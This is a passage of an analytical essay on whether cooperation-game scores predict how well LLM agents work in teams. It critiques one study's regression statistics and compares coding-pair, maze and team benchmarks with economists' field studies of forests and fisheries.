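The first regression used 34 models, excluding one that could not reliably produce valid answers in the game with sanctions. It had ten predictors that vary only between models, six of them game behaviours and four of them measures of size or ability. Many of the models are also related. Of the 41 in the later version, 15 belong to the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 families, and some entries are the same model with reasoning switched on or off.

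The first regression had 1,462 observations, about 43 per model, but a model's game scores are the same in all of them. The published formula has no term for the ways in which a model does better or worse than its predictors imply, so it treats the 43 observations as more independent than they probably are. The usual correction multiplies the width of an interval by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of observations per model and ρ is the share of the unexplained variation that comes from differences between models. If ρ were 0.2, the intervals should be about three times as wide. The effect of weakest-link effort on completion would then run from −6 to +36 points, and the effect of O-ring withdrawal from −34 to −9. The second would still exclude zero.

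Kumar and colleagues did check whether the report scores affected their estimates of how a model plays. This can happen because their main method estimates game behaviour and its effect on reports together. When they estimated game behaviour first, without using the reports, most effects kept their direction. But the share of variation in quality that the regression explained fell from 53% to 41%, so part of the original fit came from the scores' influence on the estimates.

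The controls for ability may not remove its effect, because some of the test scores are doubtful. Qwen3.5-9B scores 51.2 on the mathematics test, below the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B at 55.2, but it scores 81.7 on a difficult science test, compared with 22.9 for the smaller model. If the mathematics scores are a poor measure of ability, differences caused by ability may be wrongly attributed to game behaviour.

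The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, is a smaller concern. Its ratings of 50 reports differed from those of two experts by an average of 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Such errors mostly cancel out over thousands of reports, unless the judge systematically scores the style of certain models higher.

Accurate predictions for models that were not used to fit the regression would be much stronger evidence. The researchers could have kept the April regression unchanged, run the six newer models (from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families) through the games, and compared their predicted report scores with the actual ones. They report no such test.

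### Did the science tasks require cooperation?

The shared budget was supposed to make the science tasks resemble the games, since one team's spending leaves less for the others. But the budget seems to have rarely run short. At the experiment's prices, the typical model used about 20 cents per run, and 39 of the 41 models averaged less than the smallest budget, 50 cents. In the first version, a larger budget had no detectable effect on any outcome.

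The agents also had little temptation to free-ride. They were all working on the same report and had no private payoffs, so an agent that saved its effort gained nothing at the others' expense. The tasks required them to pass on useful results and build on one another's work. A game that measures resistance to temptation might be a valid test and still fail to predict success in such work.

Even the consistent result for O-ring production is hard to interpret. In this game, players withdraw units to do their share of the work, and if any player withdraws nothing, their group's output is zero. If everyone withdraws 6 units, both groups succeed and each player earns 14. If everyone withdraws 5, both groups fail and each player loses 5. If everyone withdraws 10, both groups succeed but each player earns only 10.

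Withdrawing less therefore avoids waste when withdrawals are above 6 but does harm when they are below it. Kumar and colleagues summarise the result as an advantage for models that invest in team production, but the regression links higher investment to worse reports. Their summary could be right only if the models with lower average withdrawals were mostly avoiding waste. The share of games in which both groups succeed would be a clearer measure than the average withdrawal.

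The study has no solo condition either, so it cannot show whether one agent doing all four jobs would have written an equally good report. Solo scores would also be a better control than general tests of knowledge, because they would measure ability on the same work.

### Changing how a model plays

If cooperative play and good teamwork have a common cause, such as general ability, making a model play more cooperatively may not improve its work. Kumar and colleagues tested a prompt that asked agents to consider what others know and intend. The prompt moved play 0.038 closer to the social optimum (on a scale where 0 is the optimum and 1 is the selfish equilibrium), but it did not improve the accuracy or quality of reports.

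In the first version, the researchers concluded that the prompt reduced completion, but the estimated fall is 0.9 points, with an interval from −3.7 to +1.7, which includes zero. For the later version, they also compared runs that differed only in this prompt and found no significant change in how often one team used another's work.

These results don't support the idea that better game play causes better teamwork, but they are only weak evidence against it, because the prompt barely changed how the models played. Training could provide a stronger test. Hsing and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B, one on cooperative arguments and the other on general reasoning. Researchers could run both copies through the science tasks to see whether a large change in play affects the work.

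### Two programmers or one

Researchers can also measure teamwork directly in realistic work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other but not see each other's code. Software then merged their changes, and the pair succeeded only if the result passed the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent added both features.

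The first results, from January 2026, cover five models. The last column adjusts for the difficulty of the tasks.

| Model | Solo success | Success in pairs | Share of solo performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 60% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 68% |

The models have the same ranking alone and in pairs. A game score could therefore predict success in pairs only because it correlates with programming skill. To be useful, it should predict which of two models that program equally well alone will do better in a pair. The share of its solo performance that a model keeps in a pair comes closer to measuring this, but it overrates models that solve almost nothing alone, since they have little to lose. Only one of these five models, Qwen3-30B, also appears in the study by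 Kumar and colleagues, so their results can't show whether game scores predict success in pairs beyond what solo skill predicts.

The extra work that always comes with dividing a task is unlikely to explain the lower scores. In the version of their study for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of human developers solved about nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for agents. Even when each agent could add its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

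Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not make them more successful. With GPT-5, the two agents' changes merged cleanly and passed the tests in 20% of tasks when they could communicate and 14% when they could not. After the researchers automatically repaired conflicting edits, both figures were 28%.

In one failure, two agents were adding options to a function that sorts items into groups. They exchanged ten messages, mostly about which lines each would edit. One of the new options determined whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value. The first agent correctly treated them as the same by default, the second reported the opposite setting, and neither noticed the disagreement.

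This suggests a poor match with many of the games in cooperation suites. The programmers shared a goal but had to discover that they understood a detail differently. A public goods game doesn't require that skill, because players only choose a number between 0 and 10, and everyone knows what a contribution of 10 means.

### Mazes, newer models and better-organised teams

Performance also drops from solo to paired work in a much simpler task. *The Collaboration Gap* (November 2025) reports results for 32 models that solved mazes alone or with an identical copy. Many models that did well alone did worse in pairs, and the drop was especially severe for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. When two different models worked together, the result depended heavily on which one started the conversation. Results improved considerably when a stronger model took the first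 steps before a weaker one took over.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) gives the instructions for a related maze experiment. Each agent receives a map with some squares hidden, and the two maps together show enough to find the way. The agents must agree on every move. In one solo condition, a single agent has the complete map, so a pair faces the extra difficulties of combining the maps and reaching agreement. Giving one agent both incomplete maps would separate the two difficulties, because that agent would have to combine the maps but not negotiate.

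Later results show that teamwork can raise performance for some models and lower it for others. *TeamBench* (May 2026) compares 13 models alone and in teams with enforced roles. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 35.6% of tasks alone and 37.8% in a team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points in a team, while Gemma 4 31B lost 5.6. Models with low solo scores tended to gain the most. Luck may account for part of this pattern, since a model that scored low by chance would probably score higher on a second test even without teammates.

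A team's organisation can matter as much as the model. *Relic* (September 2026) describes a new way of organising agents and tests it on 47 CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved, of 47 |
|---|---|
| One agent | 26 |
| Two agents, standard CooperBench arrangement | 13 |
| Two agents, Relic's arrangement | 28 |

The model was the same in all three cases, so its scores in the six games would have been the same too. No score for the model alone could have predicted that one pair would solve more than twice as many tasks as the other. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the CooperBench researchers argue that agents need training in collaboration and that better prompts will not be enough. The result qualifies that conclusion, since some of the loss evidently disappears without retraining the model. The difference between 26 and 28 is too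 small to establish that Relic's pairs are better than one agent.

Agents still find larger teams difficult. *CoCoBench* (August 2026) tests agents that plan physical tasks together. The average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 lost comparatively little, while the small model InternVL3.5-8B fell from 16.9% to 7.7%.

Khatua and colleagues found a steeper fall on 46 coding tasks, from 68.6% success with two agents to 30.0% with four. If each agent adds a feature, some of that fall is expected because more features have to succeed. Two features that each independently succeed 83% of the time will both succeed in about 69% of tasks, and four will all succeed in about 47%. The remaining gap between 47% and 30% is better evidence of a coordination problem.

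### From laboratory games to forests and fisheries

Economists have long asked the same question about people, and some of their games do predict behaviour outside the laboratory. In 2010, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld published a study of 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. Members played a public goods game designed to identify conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. Groups with more conditional cooperators had forests in better condition. Their members also spent more time on patrols, which plausibly helped protect the forests.

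Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt reported a similar result for individuals in 2011. Brazilian fishers who contributed more in a public goods game used nets and traps with larger openings, which let young animals escape. This reduced their own catch but helped preserve the stock for everyone.

The finding by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, mentioned earlier, is less encouraging. Participants' behaviour in the games was only weakly linked to how they responded to real requests for help or donations, and to their own accounts of past behaviour.

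The difference may come from how closely the game resembles the situation outside it. Fishers who use a fine net gain at the expense of others who depend on the same stock, much like free-riders in a public goods game. By contrast, someone who declines to help a stranger may just be in a hurry. This explanation is tentative because it comes from comparing a few studies that also differ in their participants and methods.

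A better experiment with agents would give each team in the science tasks its own targets and a shared budget small enough to run out, so that overspending would help one team and harm the others. The amount agents take in a common-pool game should then predict overspending better than it predicts the quality of a report written when the budget is ample. For coding pairs, a more promising game would give two players different information about the same object and test whether they notice that their descriptions disagree.
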